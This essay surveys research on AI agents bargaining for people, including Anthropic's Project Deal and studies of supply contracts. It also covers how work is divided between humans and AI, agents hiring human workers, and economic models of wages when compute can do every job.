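Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company set up among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. The 69 employees who volunteered each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers became instructions for a Claude agent that represented them. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

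Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not learn that the models differed until the end. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people brought in the goods and exchanged them afterward. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

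Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, it could compare how the same person did with each. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, compared with an average of 5.4 deals in the real market. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each effect was about a fifth of a typical price. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

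These estimates cover only the deals agents chose to make. As Anthropic acknowledges, they overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities. Anthropic also reports average prices of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That gap is more than twice what the item-by-item estimates imply, so differences between the items probably explain part of it.

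A seller gains from a higher price exactly what the buyer loses. If both switch from Haiku to Opus, their effects on the price nearly cancel, and it rises by about 23 cents. Each has a reason to upgrade, but as a pair they gain almost nothing through the price. Some of the extra deals may also come at other people's expense, since an item that one agent buys is no longer available to others. The real market, where every agent was Opus, closed 186 deals, and the other three averaged about 199. One of those three was also all Opus, but the totals don't suggest that a market with Haiku agents trades less.

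Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them ranked what Haiku had got them higher. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because with so few people a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with anything from no preference to a fairly strong one. The rankings also covered everything people had bought and sold, and getting the right item may matter more to them than a few dollars.

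In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no detectable difference to whether items sold or at what price, after adjusting for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. The choice of model mattered more. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found a similar pattern with older models, where larger models in one family paid less as buyers and earned more as sellers. In their tests the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal.

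### The total and the split

The total gain from a trade depends on what the item is worth to each side, which the price does not show. For example, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already had. To measure the total gain, researchers have to set each side's value for the item themselves.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this with a supply contract. A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller does not. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The quantity determines their combined profit, and the payment divides it. An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost the pair $30, so the best order equals average demand. That order earns them about $1,560,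 averaged over the two kinds of buyer.

Liang and Xu had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargain with the weaker GPT-5-mini, trying each model in both roles, and had each model bargain with a copy of itself. Every pairing played 240 times and always reached a deal.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
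| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |

When a stronger and a weaker model trade, swapping their roles changes the total earnings by less than 1 per cent but greatly changes the split between buyer and seller. The seller earns $251 more when the stronger model sells, and the buyer earns $262 more when the stronger model buys.

However, swapping roles changes both agents at once. Upgrading only the seller from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, while the buyer remains GPT-5-mini, raises the seller's profit by $154 and lowers the buyer's by $93. The remaining $61 is additional joint profit, because the pair agree on better quantities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 together earn 7 per cent more than two copies of GPT-5-mini.

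The total is also less stable if time is valuable. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out longer, averaging 2.46 rounds to GPT-5-mini's 2.03. Liang and Xu gave the agents a cost of delay, and with that included, the pair with the stronger seller kept 74.7 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 81.5 per cent for the pair with the stronger buyer. This matters little for most purchases, since AI agents can exchange a round of messages in seconds.

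*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in their quality and number. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats Project Deal and similar studies as early evidence of losses from this inequality. It mentions two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability.

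Liang and Xu's figures can be used to estimate roughly what matching agents by ability would do. Suppose one seller and one buyer have GPT-5.2, and another seller and buyer have GPT-5-mini. If each strong agent deals with a weak one, the two people with weak agents earn $1,242 between them. If each agent deals with one of equal ability, the same two people earn $1,432, 15 per cent more, while the total for all four people falls by only about 1 per cent. The people with strong agents would earn 13 per cent less, so they would have little reason to join voluntarily.

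### Patience, vendors and training

In the standard economic theory of bargaining, the split does not depend on which party is cleverer. Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known model in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each round of delay multiplies the gain's value to party 1 by *d*₁ and to party 2 by *d*₂, both below 1. A more patient party has a higher *d*. Each accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as refusing and making the next proposal. Party 1, proposing first, therefore offers party 2 just enough to make waiting pointless, and keeps a share of

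(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

If *d*₁ is 0.9 and *d*₂ is 0.4, party 1 gets 94 per cent when it proposes first and 84 per cent when party 2 does. Intelligence does not appear in the formula because the theory assumes that both parties bargain perfectly. If that is right, a stronger model's advantage depends on its opponent's mistakes, and would disappear against a weaker model that could avoid them.

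Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other and with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share ranged from about 26 per cent when the buyer was impatient to about 67 per cent when the seller was. Swapping the two models' roles changed the buyer's share by only 17 points, from 35 to 52 per cent. Because the user writes the prompt, the owner of a weak agent can partly choose how patient it is. Aggressive instructions failed in Project Deal, but the other agent there had no reason to know about them, whereas Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's patience.

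When models come from different companies, capability poorly predicts which one gets the larger share. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, earned $467 selling to GPT-5.2, while the mid-range GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to the same buyer. Qwen3-Max also leaves most of the gain to the buyer when it bargains with a copy of itself, so it seems to be a soft seller regardless of the buyer. Liang and Xu could not determine what in its training caused this.

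A small model can also learn to bargain. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers from Google's Gemma 4 family to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. Scores ran from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525, about the same as the frontier models Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6 Terra (0.504). Training raised its score to 0.601. This gain may not carry over to unfamiliar markets, since the model showed no detectable improvement in 128 negotiations over used cars, which were not part of its training.

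Some contract terms in these negotiations matter more to one side than to the other, so both sides can gain by conceding what they care about less. A better seller could therefore raise the combined score or take a larger share of it. With the original training settings, the buyer's losses accounted for 88 per cent of the 12-billion-parameter model's improvement as seller and 93 per cent of the largest model's. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, these figures fell to 55 and 48 per cent and the combined score rose. In both cases they rewarded the seller only for its own result, so any increase in the combined score was a by-product.

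### Missed deals and bad deals

Hard bargaining can make both sides lose a worthwhile deal. Neither knows the other's limit, so one may hold out for a better price than the other can offer. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, when limits are private, no voluntary bargaining procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) examined 15,000 negotiations, partly to see how often AI agents miss mutually beneficial trades. Five models, mostly from 2025, each played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 listings. In 400 of these, the highest price the buyer would pay was at or above the lowest the seller would accept, so a deal could benefit both. In the other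 200, no price could suit both sides.

As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 closed 98.0 per cent of possible deals, while Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86.4 per cent. Flash did worst when the buyer's limit was low, closing 80 per cent in the second-lowest fifth of cases and 90 per cent in the highest fifth. A low limit leaves less room above the seller's minimum, so clumsy bargaining more easily ends without a deal.

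Flash missed these deals even though it gave ground faster than any other buyer, and its negotiations ended soonest. It closed a much higher share as a seller, 94.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-strongest bargainer overall, conceded slowly and had the lowest rate among sellers, 91.7 per cent. Missed deals can therefore come from skilful bargaining as well as from weakness.

Even Flash lost more by accepting a small share of the gain than by missing deals. As a buyer, it got 24.3 per cent of the available gain when it reached a deal, compared with 47.2 per cent for o3. If we count missed deals as zero gain, Flash captured 21 per cent of the possible gain and o3 captured 46 per cent. If Flash had closed as many deals as o3 on its own usual terms, it would still have captured only about 24 per cent.

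Newer models seem to miss very few deals. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without agreement, although this leaves out the 10.9 per cent of negotiations that a model started and never returned to. The models still differed in the prices they negotiated. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, their scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7.

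A weak agent can also accept a deal it should refuse. In the 200 listings where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit to o3 in 11.5 per cent of cases, and Flash did so in 9.5 per cent. When o3 faced a copy of itself, neither side accepted a loss. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the oldest and weakest models, in 0.6 per cent between mid-range models, and never between flagship models.

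These failures undermine the guarantee that trade leaves neither side worse off than it would be alone. The right to refuse protects a party only if its agent recognises a bad offer and turns it down. If the owner knows the price limit, ordinary software can easily check the price before the agent signs. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. It would prevent losses but not a bad split of the gains, since a deal that gives the weaker side one dollar of gain would pass.

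### Goods that already exist

All these experiments examine how agents divide gains and whether they reach a deal, but they do not test Ricardo's claim about specialisation. The bike and the snowboard in Project Deal existed before the market opened, and agents could only transfer them between owners. Such a trade creates a gain when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, regardless of what either could have produced.

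*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players gain by trading coloured chips. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, moving the chip from the first to the second creates 70 cents of value without any production. With three colours of chip, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents 62 per cent. A statistical program written for the game reached 74 to 80 per cent across its different versions. The total gain can therefore depend on how well agents bargain even when they produce nothing, especially when they have several goods to exchange. In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two Claude Sonnet 5 agents swapped one unit of each good when they knew little about each other's preferences, and two units of each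 when they knew somewhat more, which doubled the total gain.

The supply contract involves production, but the seller's cost is $30 a unit whichever model sells. GPT-5.2's greater ability therefore affects the terms it can negotiate but not what its side can make. Liang and Xu also assigned the roles of buyer and seller, so neither agent had to work out what to produce.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents make and barter goods, but each can produce only one kind and needs the others, so the design forces it to specialise. In *CollabSim* (2026), each agent can make one shape at a special cost and other shapes at the regular cost, and can also buy shapes from other agents to fill its orders. Researchers could use this set-up to test whether agents learn to specialise on their own.

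An experiment matching Ricardo's case would need one agent to be worse at making every shape, but by different margins, and both agents to have limited production time and the option of working alone. In the supply-chain game, both sides get nothing if they fail to reach a deal, so the stronger agent needs one as much as the weaker agent does. An agent that can produce everything for itself can reject a poor offer. Such an experiment would still require goods to change hands only by agreement, a rule that a sufficiently powerful party might not have to obey.

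## Human steps inside work done by AI

Plans and test runs are easy examples of trade because an operator can sell one without the other, but most jobs are harder to divide. A data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it, and each step depends on the one before. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step may belong with AI even when a person does it better, because handing it to the person means that somebody has to stop and check the work so far. A firm that considers each step separately, and gives it to whichever of the two does it at the lower cost, can therefore divide the job badly.

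### The cost of a checkpoint

In their model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm wants to use as little of its worker's time as possible. The worker can do a step by hand, or prompt AI to do it and check the output, repeating until the output is right. If prompting and checking one attempt takes *t* minutes and AI succeeds with probability *q*, the worker needs an average of 1/*q* attempts, which take an average of *t*/*q* minutes.

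When several consecutive steps go to AI, the worker can skip the checks in between and look only at the final output. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain. A failure at any step spoils the whole attempt, so a chain of *n* steps costs

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time for one attempt at the last step. The AI's own running time costs nothing in this model, as it would under a flat subscription.

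Suppose a job has three steps. AI succeeds at each 95 per cent of the time, and each attempt that the worker checks takes 10 minutes. The worker can do the middle step by hand in 6 minutes but needs 15 for each of the others. Taken separately, each step takes an average of about 10.5 minutes with AI, so it seems the worker should do the middle step and leave the other two to AI.

| Arrangement | Worker's time in minutes |
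|---|---|
| AI does steps 1 and 3, with a check on each; the worker does step 2 | 27.1 |
| AI does step 1, with a check, then steps 2 and 3 as a chain | 21.6 |
| AI does all three steps as one chain | 11.7 |

The worker's speed at the middle step hardly matters. Someone who could do it instantly would still need 21 minutes for the whole job, because the AI's work on the first step must be checked separately before anyone builds on it. Using the worker for the middle step is worthwhile only if AI succeeds at that step less than about 41 per cent of the time.

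Demirer and colleagues prove a general version of this. However much better a person is at a step, some neighbouring steps would make it quickest to give that step to AI. In one of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 per cent of the time. The step before it takes 25 minutes to do by hand and just as long to check, but AI almost always gets it right. The three steps take 35.4 minutes when each is assigned separately and 15.6 minutes when AI does them as a chain. The chain is faster, even though it needs about four attempts, because nobody spends 25 minutes doing or checking the first step.

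The effect only favours AI. Steps done by hand cost no less when they are next to each other, so if AI does a step at lower cost on its own, the firm has no reason to return it to the worker.

Demirer and colleagues use "comparative advantage" in a narrower sense than Ricardo, so this does not refute him. In their sense, a worker has a comparative advantage in a step if, considering that step alone, doing it by hand takes less of the worker's time than having AI do it and checking the result. The true opportunity cost includes the extra checks. In the three-step example, moving the middle step from the chain to the worker adds about 15 minutes, so leaving it to AI uses less of the worker's time. Checking is a transaction cost, which Ricardo's example leaves out, and here its size depends on who does the neighbouring steps. Handovers between AI models had similar hidden costs.

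The result depends on how checking works. The model assumes that the final check takes the same time however many unchecked steps come before it. Demirer and colleagues accept that each unchecked step might add time, but say that chains are still worthwhile if the added time is small enough. In the three-step example, each unchecked step would have to add about 6.6 minutes to every check before the worker was worth using again.

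In the model, the worker also catches every mistake at the end, although a wrong figure from an early step may be invisible in a finished report. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, but if AI fails at a step because it lacks information, retrying won't help. A person is therefore least likely to be replaced at steps where mistakes are hard to see later or where the person knows something the AI does not.

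### How the order of work matters

Two jobs made of the same steps can use different amounts of AI if the steps come in a different order. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with four steps, two of them hard for AI and two fairly easy. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. An AI attempt takes 6 minutes, including checking, but succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, so a single easy step is slightly quicker by hand on average. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker does all four, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can chain them, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. The number of a worker's tasks that AI can do is therefore only a rough guide to how many it will take over.

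The change can also be sudden. In another example, a hard step comes just before an easy one, and AI gradually improves at both. For a long time the firm uses AI only for the easy step. Then, at a certain level of quality, having AI do both steps in a chain becomes cheaper, and the worker loses the hard step too. AI still fails at the hard step more than half the time at that point. The worker would still be the better choice if that step were done on its own, so comparing their own performance with the AI's would not warn them of the risk.

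Over a longer period, firms can also redraw jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage reflects all the skills the job requires, even when the worker isn't using them. A university therefore pays a professor's rate for wiping the board. A cleaner would charge less, but the lecture would have to stop until one arrived. The cost of a handover thus keeps the task with someone who has no comparative advantage in it. AI reduces both the skill that a broad job requires, which favors broader jobs, and the cost of passing work between narrow jobs, which favors narrower ones. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

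### Evidence from lists of tasks

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people already use it for, and the order they come in. They took the steps from O\*NET, an American database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Earlier research had rated which of these tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to the same list. O\*NET does not put tasks in order, so Demirer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini arrange each occupation's tasks in the most plausible sequence.

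They also used a catalogue of business processes such as procurement and after-sales service. Its 13,482 steps are in an order that working groups of practitioners wrote down. The catalogue has no information about AI use, so they gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task, if the match was close enough.

In both collections, the steps that people use AI for tend to be next to each other. Runs of these steps average 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes, which is longer than chance would produce, but most runs are a single step.

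The closest test of the theorem compares similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task just before it did, and equally so if the task just after it did. When Demirer and colleagues compared only tasks within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity, the difference shrank to 4 to 6 points. This is still substantial, since people use AI for only about 13 per cent of O\*NET tasks. Tasks two places away no longer made a clear difference.

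This test relies entirely on the order that GPT-5-mini produced, because the business processes contained too few comparable steps to repeat the test on them. A language model might put similar tasks side by side, and similar tasks tend to suit AI equally well, which would create the same pattern without any chaining. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts and got similar results. Their method also recovered much of the true order in processes where people or computer logs had recorded it. These checks make an artefact less likely but do not rule it out.

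The data show that people use AI for neighbouring tasks, but even with better ordering they would not show whether anyone checked the output in between. Someone who has just used Claude to analyse data may keep using it to draft the report, reading everything along the way. This would also produce clusters, but it would save no checks.

The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those with more scattered suitable steps used AI less, as the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues found no clear effect across occupations, where GPT-5-mini supplied the order of work. They describe all these results as associations because nobody had experimentally varied the order of work or the use of AI.

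### Radiologists with an AI opinion

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of more than 100 experiments that combined people with AI. Only three of these experiments gave people and AI the parts of a task that each did better. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the lesson was to combine the two for creative work, while decisions may go better with one or the other alone.

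Radiology is a popular example of how such a division might work. Econlib suggests that AI will read the images and people will still decide what to do next. But reading an image can require knowledge of the patient. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be blood, or pus from pneumonia, and if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. Each radiologist assessed X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

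The AI system saw only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. Radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on a patient, and slightly longer when they saw the AI's estimates.

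Agarwal and colleagues found that the average combined gains and losses. The AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the disease, and did harm when it was unsure. Using a statistical model, they attribute this to two mistakes by the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Two readers of the same image can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

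A statistical combination of the AI's estimates with the radiologists' own answers was more accurate than 86 per cent of radiologists. But as long as people combine the two badly, it is usually better to give each case to the radiologist or the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how to divide cases when checking for cloudy patches on the lung, pricing a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, AI should decide nearly all cases. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should take part in about half, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The division that minimised errors also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

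People keep half of the work in this calculation even though the AI is better than most of them overall. They have an absolute advantage on the cases where the AI's predictions are uncertain. The AI costs nothing to run in the calculation, so the firm never needs a radiologist to free up the AI's time, whereas in Ricardo's argument it would. Part of the radiologists' advantage came from clinical notes, which privacy law and logistics made hard to use for training the AI. That part might not last against a newer system that can read the notes.

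In the chaining model, having AI do a step and then checking its work is worthwhile only if that takes less time than doing the step by hand. In the experiment, it took radiologists just as long, so the time savings came from letting AI decide alone.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a later study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

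Teams can do better when they are making something. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI agent made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams made better images. This suggests giving the text to AI and the images to people, the kind of split that was rare in the older experiments.

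### People hired by AI agents

In all these cases a firm or a researcher decides which steps people do. Since February 2026, AI agents have also been able to look for human workers on a marketplace called RentAHuman, where they can search by skill and location, post tasks and pay people. The Decoder reported that early offers included $100 for holding up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign" and $5 for taking photos.

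Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site two weeks after it opened. Excluding two joke listings priced at around a million dollars, offers ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. More than a third were below $10. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. This share only roughly indicates how many buyers were AI agents, because people can also use those channels and agents can use the ordinary website.

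These are asking prices, and few of the listings seem to have led to paid work. Only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the position. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. The site claimed 539,000 workers within two weeks, and the 303 listings drew almost 51,000 applications. With so many workers and so few buyers, competition should push the price down towards the least that workers will accept, and nearly all the gain should go to the buyer.

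Checking the work is a problem in this market too, because an AI agent cannot go and look at the result. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks posted by late May, all but one on RentAHuman. Almost half required physical action, 37 per cent called for a photo as proof and 31 per cent for proof of identity. The worker bears much of this transaction cost in time and lost privacy, which the posted price does not show.

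Of the listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots, 75 per cent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of listings from accounts labelled human. But there were only 72 agent or bot listings, from 20 account names, and the labels are unreliable. In the February data, every listing that came through a software channel was labelled "human".

The buyer's identity matters if a worker does not get paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract must belong to somebody else, such as the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. Current law does not settle who that is.

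Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, avoided this uncertainty by employing the workers itself. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop did not need. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so their wages do not depend on Luna's success. Another of the company's agents recruited a barista for a café, handling the process from job advert to offer.

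These arrangements are closer to trade than Delegent was, because a worker, unlike a small model, can turn down the job. But they do not show a stronger party buying from a weaker one that it could outperform, since people still have an absolute advantage over software in physical work. Luna hired people because it could not stock shelves or serve customers itself, and an agent pays for a photograph of a street because it cannot take one.

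## Wages when computing power can do every job

RentAHuman's customers hire people for work that software can't do at all. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith instead supposes that AI, with some help from robotics, becomes better than people at every task. He argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

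The argument rests on the opportunity cost of compute. Smith compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway. Anyone can copy an AI model, but unlike human brains and muscles, each copy needs compute to run, and the world has a limited amount of it at any given moment.

Suppose a given amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. It makes more sense to use it for engineering and send the patient to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Smith adds that AI could make society very rich. If income per head reached $10 million a year, people would hardly hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

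Many readers took Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* as a promise. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he explained in a new introduction that he had only called this outcome possible. It depends on some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as scarce compute or restrictions on data centres' use of land and energy. He now favours some legal restriction of the latter kind.

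*What will remain for people to do* gives the same argument as one of three reasons to expect paid work to survive machines that can do everything. *Why I'm worried about job loss* accepts that some human labour would remain valuable, but points out that we can't infer from this how many jobs there would be or what they would pay. Both depend largely on the price of compute.

### Newman's objections

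The blogger Steve Newman objected that human work would be worse and that dealing with people involves overhead. A reader defended Smith in the comments on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, arguing that people would be cheap enough to make up for both problems. All the available AI would be busy with things like fusion research and curing diseases, the reader wrote, so anyone who wanted an AI doctor would have to outbid those projects.

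This defence works only while compute is expensive, as Smith's own figures show. At $2,000, nobody buys the AI appointment, so the human doctor can charge up to $200. If compute becomes more plentiful and its price falls to $900, a patient who buys the AI appointment comes out $100 ahead, so the human doctor can charge at most $100 to match that. If the human appointment also has $50 of extra overhead, the limit falls to $50. Once compute costs $800, the doctor can charge nothing even without overhead. This assumes that the patient wants a single appointment and that five mediocre ones are no substitute for a good one.

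Newman's main objection was that the supply of AI can keep growing. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange, Newman (2024) imagined a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. The overlord would put every spare resource into chip factories and power plants, and turn farmland into solar farms. Hiring people because compute is scarce now would be shortsighted if the resources that keep them alive could produce more compute later.

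Smith replied that it depends on how easily energy can be turned into compute. He had pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, as a sign that something other than energy holds back production. Newman answered that the world could still build more factories, of an older type if necessary. Smith agreed but argued that if technology sets no limit, governments could set one by capping the energy that goes to data centres. They could also nationalise natural resources and share the proceeds, as Alaska does with its oil fund.

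Smith and Newman ended up largely agreeing that comparative advantage should leave plenty of work for people if there is a natural or legal limit on AI. Without a limit, they thought many people could become poor unless governments share out the wealth. Smith added that this danger arises only if AI replaces human skills of every kind. Newman did not expect a natural limit, so he thought the outcome would depend on policy.

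Readers of Noahpinion also argued that cheap compute would make opportunity costs irrelevant. Smith replied that no amount of abundance could do this, because more AI produces more wealth, which raises demand for AI in its best uses. One reader pointed out that the best uses run out. If an AI costs a cent an hour to run and earns $1,000 an hour trading stocks, people will start more copies until another trader would earn less than a doctor. They will then start copies as doctors until another doctor would earn only a cent an hour, and human doctors would have to work for less than that.

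Smith is right that compute has an opportunity cost as long as it is limited, but that cost can still fall. To find out how far, we need a model in which every kind of work can grow at once.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, provides one. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work, the quantity done is

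*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the amount people do, *Q* is the compute assigned to it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. The value of *α* can differ for every task, and it is infinite while AI cannot do the task at all. Output depends on the quantities of all kinds of work, and doubling all of them doubles output.

Restrepo assumes that every *α* eventually becomes finite and settles at some value, and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he treats compute as a bundle that includes energy, with AI controlling the machines. For social work, he assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. A perfect AI therapist who is always available might use a huge but still finite amount of compute.

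The model separates two kinds of work:

- **Bottleneck work** is essential for growth. Output cannot grow without limit unless the quantity of this work also does, or the value of one more unit of it does. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** is not essential for growth. Output can grow without limit while both the quantity of this work and the value of one more unit stay within bounds. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality and customer support.

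AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Compute can do every task, so the economy could spread it across all of them, and output can grow without limit as compute does. If people alone still did some bottleneck task, the number of people would limit how much of it got done, and the value of one more unit would rise without limit. That value would eventually exceed the value of the compute needed to do the work, making it profitable to use AI there too. Only supplementary work can remain entirely human, because its value stays limited.

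### Bread, wine and more compute

A hypothetical economy of 100 workers shows how this affects wages. Each worker can make one unit of either bread or wine in a year. AI needs 1 unit of compute to make a unit of bread and 4 to make a unit of wine. Output is the square root of bread times wine, the measure Samuelson used for real income. As in a competitive market, a worker's wage is the output that one more worker would add.

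| Compute | Bread | Wine made by people | Wine made by AI | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 600 | 500 | 100 | 25 | 250 | 1 | 40% |
| 6,000 | 3,200 | 100 | 700 | 1,600 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 60,000 | 30,200 | 100 | 7,450 | 15,100 | 1 | 0.7% |

With no compute, people make everything. Between 100 and 400 units of compute, AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine, a complete division of labour like the one between England and Portugal. Wages double over this range because bread becomes plentiful and wine becomes more valuable. Above 400 units, AI makes wine as well and wages stop rising. When compute grows tenfold from 600 to 6,000, output rises more than sixfold, wages stay at 1 and labour's share of income falls from 40 to 6.3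 per cent.

The wage stops at 1 because a worker who makes a unit of wine saves 4 units of compute. Once AI makes both goods, each unit of compute adds a quarter of a unit of output wherever it is used, so 4 units of compute are worth 1 unit of output. An employer would not pay more than 1, because the compute needed to make the wine costs 1. If the wage were lower, another employer could offer more and still save money on compute.

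The 100 workers are then equivalent to 400 extra units of compute, and total output is ¼ × (compute + 400). Restrepo shows that output takes the same form in general. If all work is bottleneck work, it approaches

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + CEU₁*H*₁ + CEU₂*H*₂ + …)

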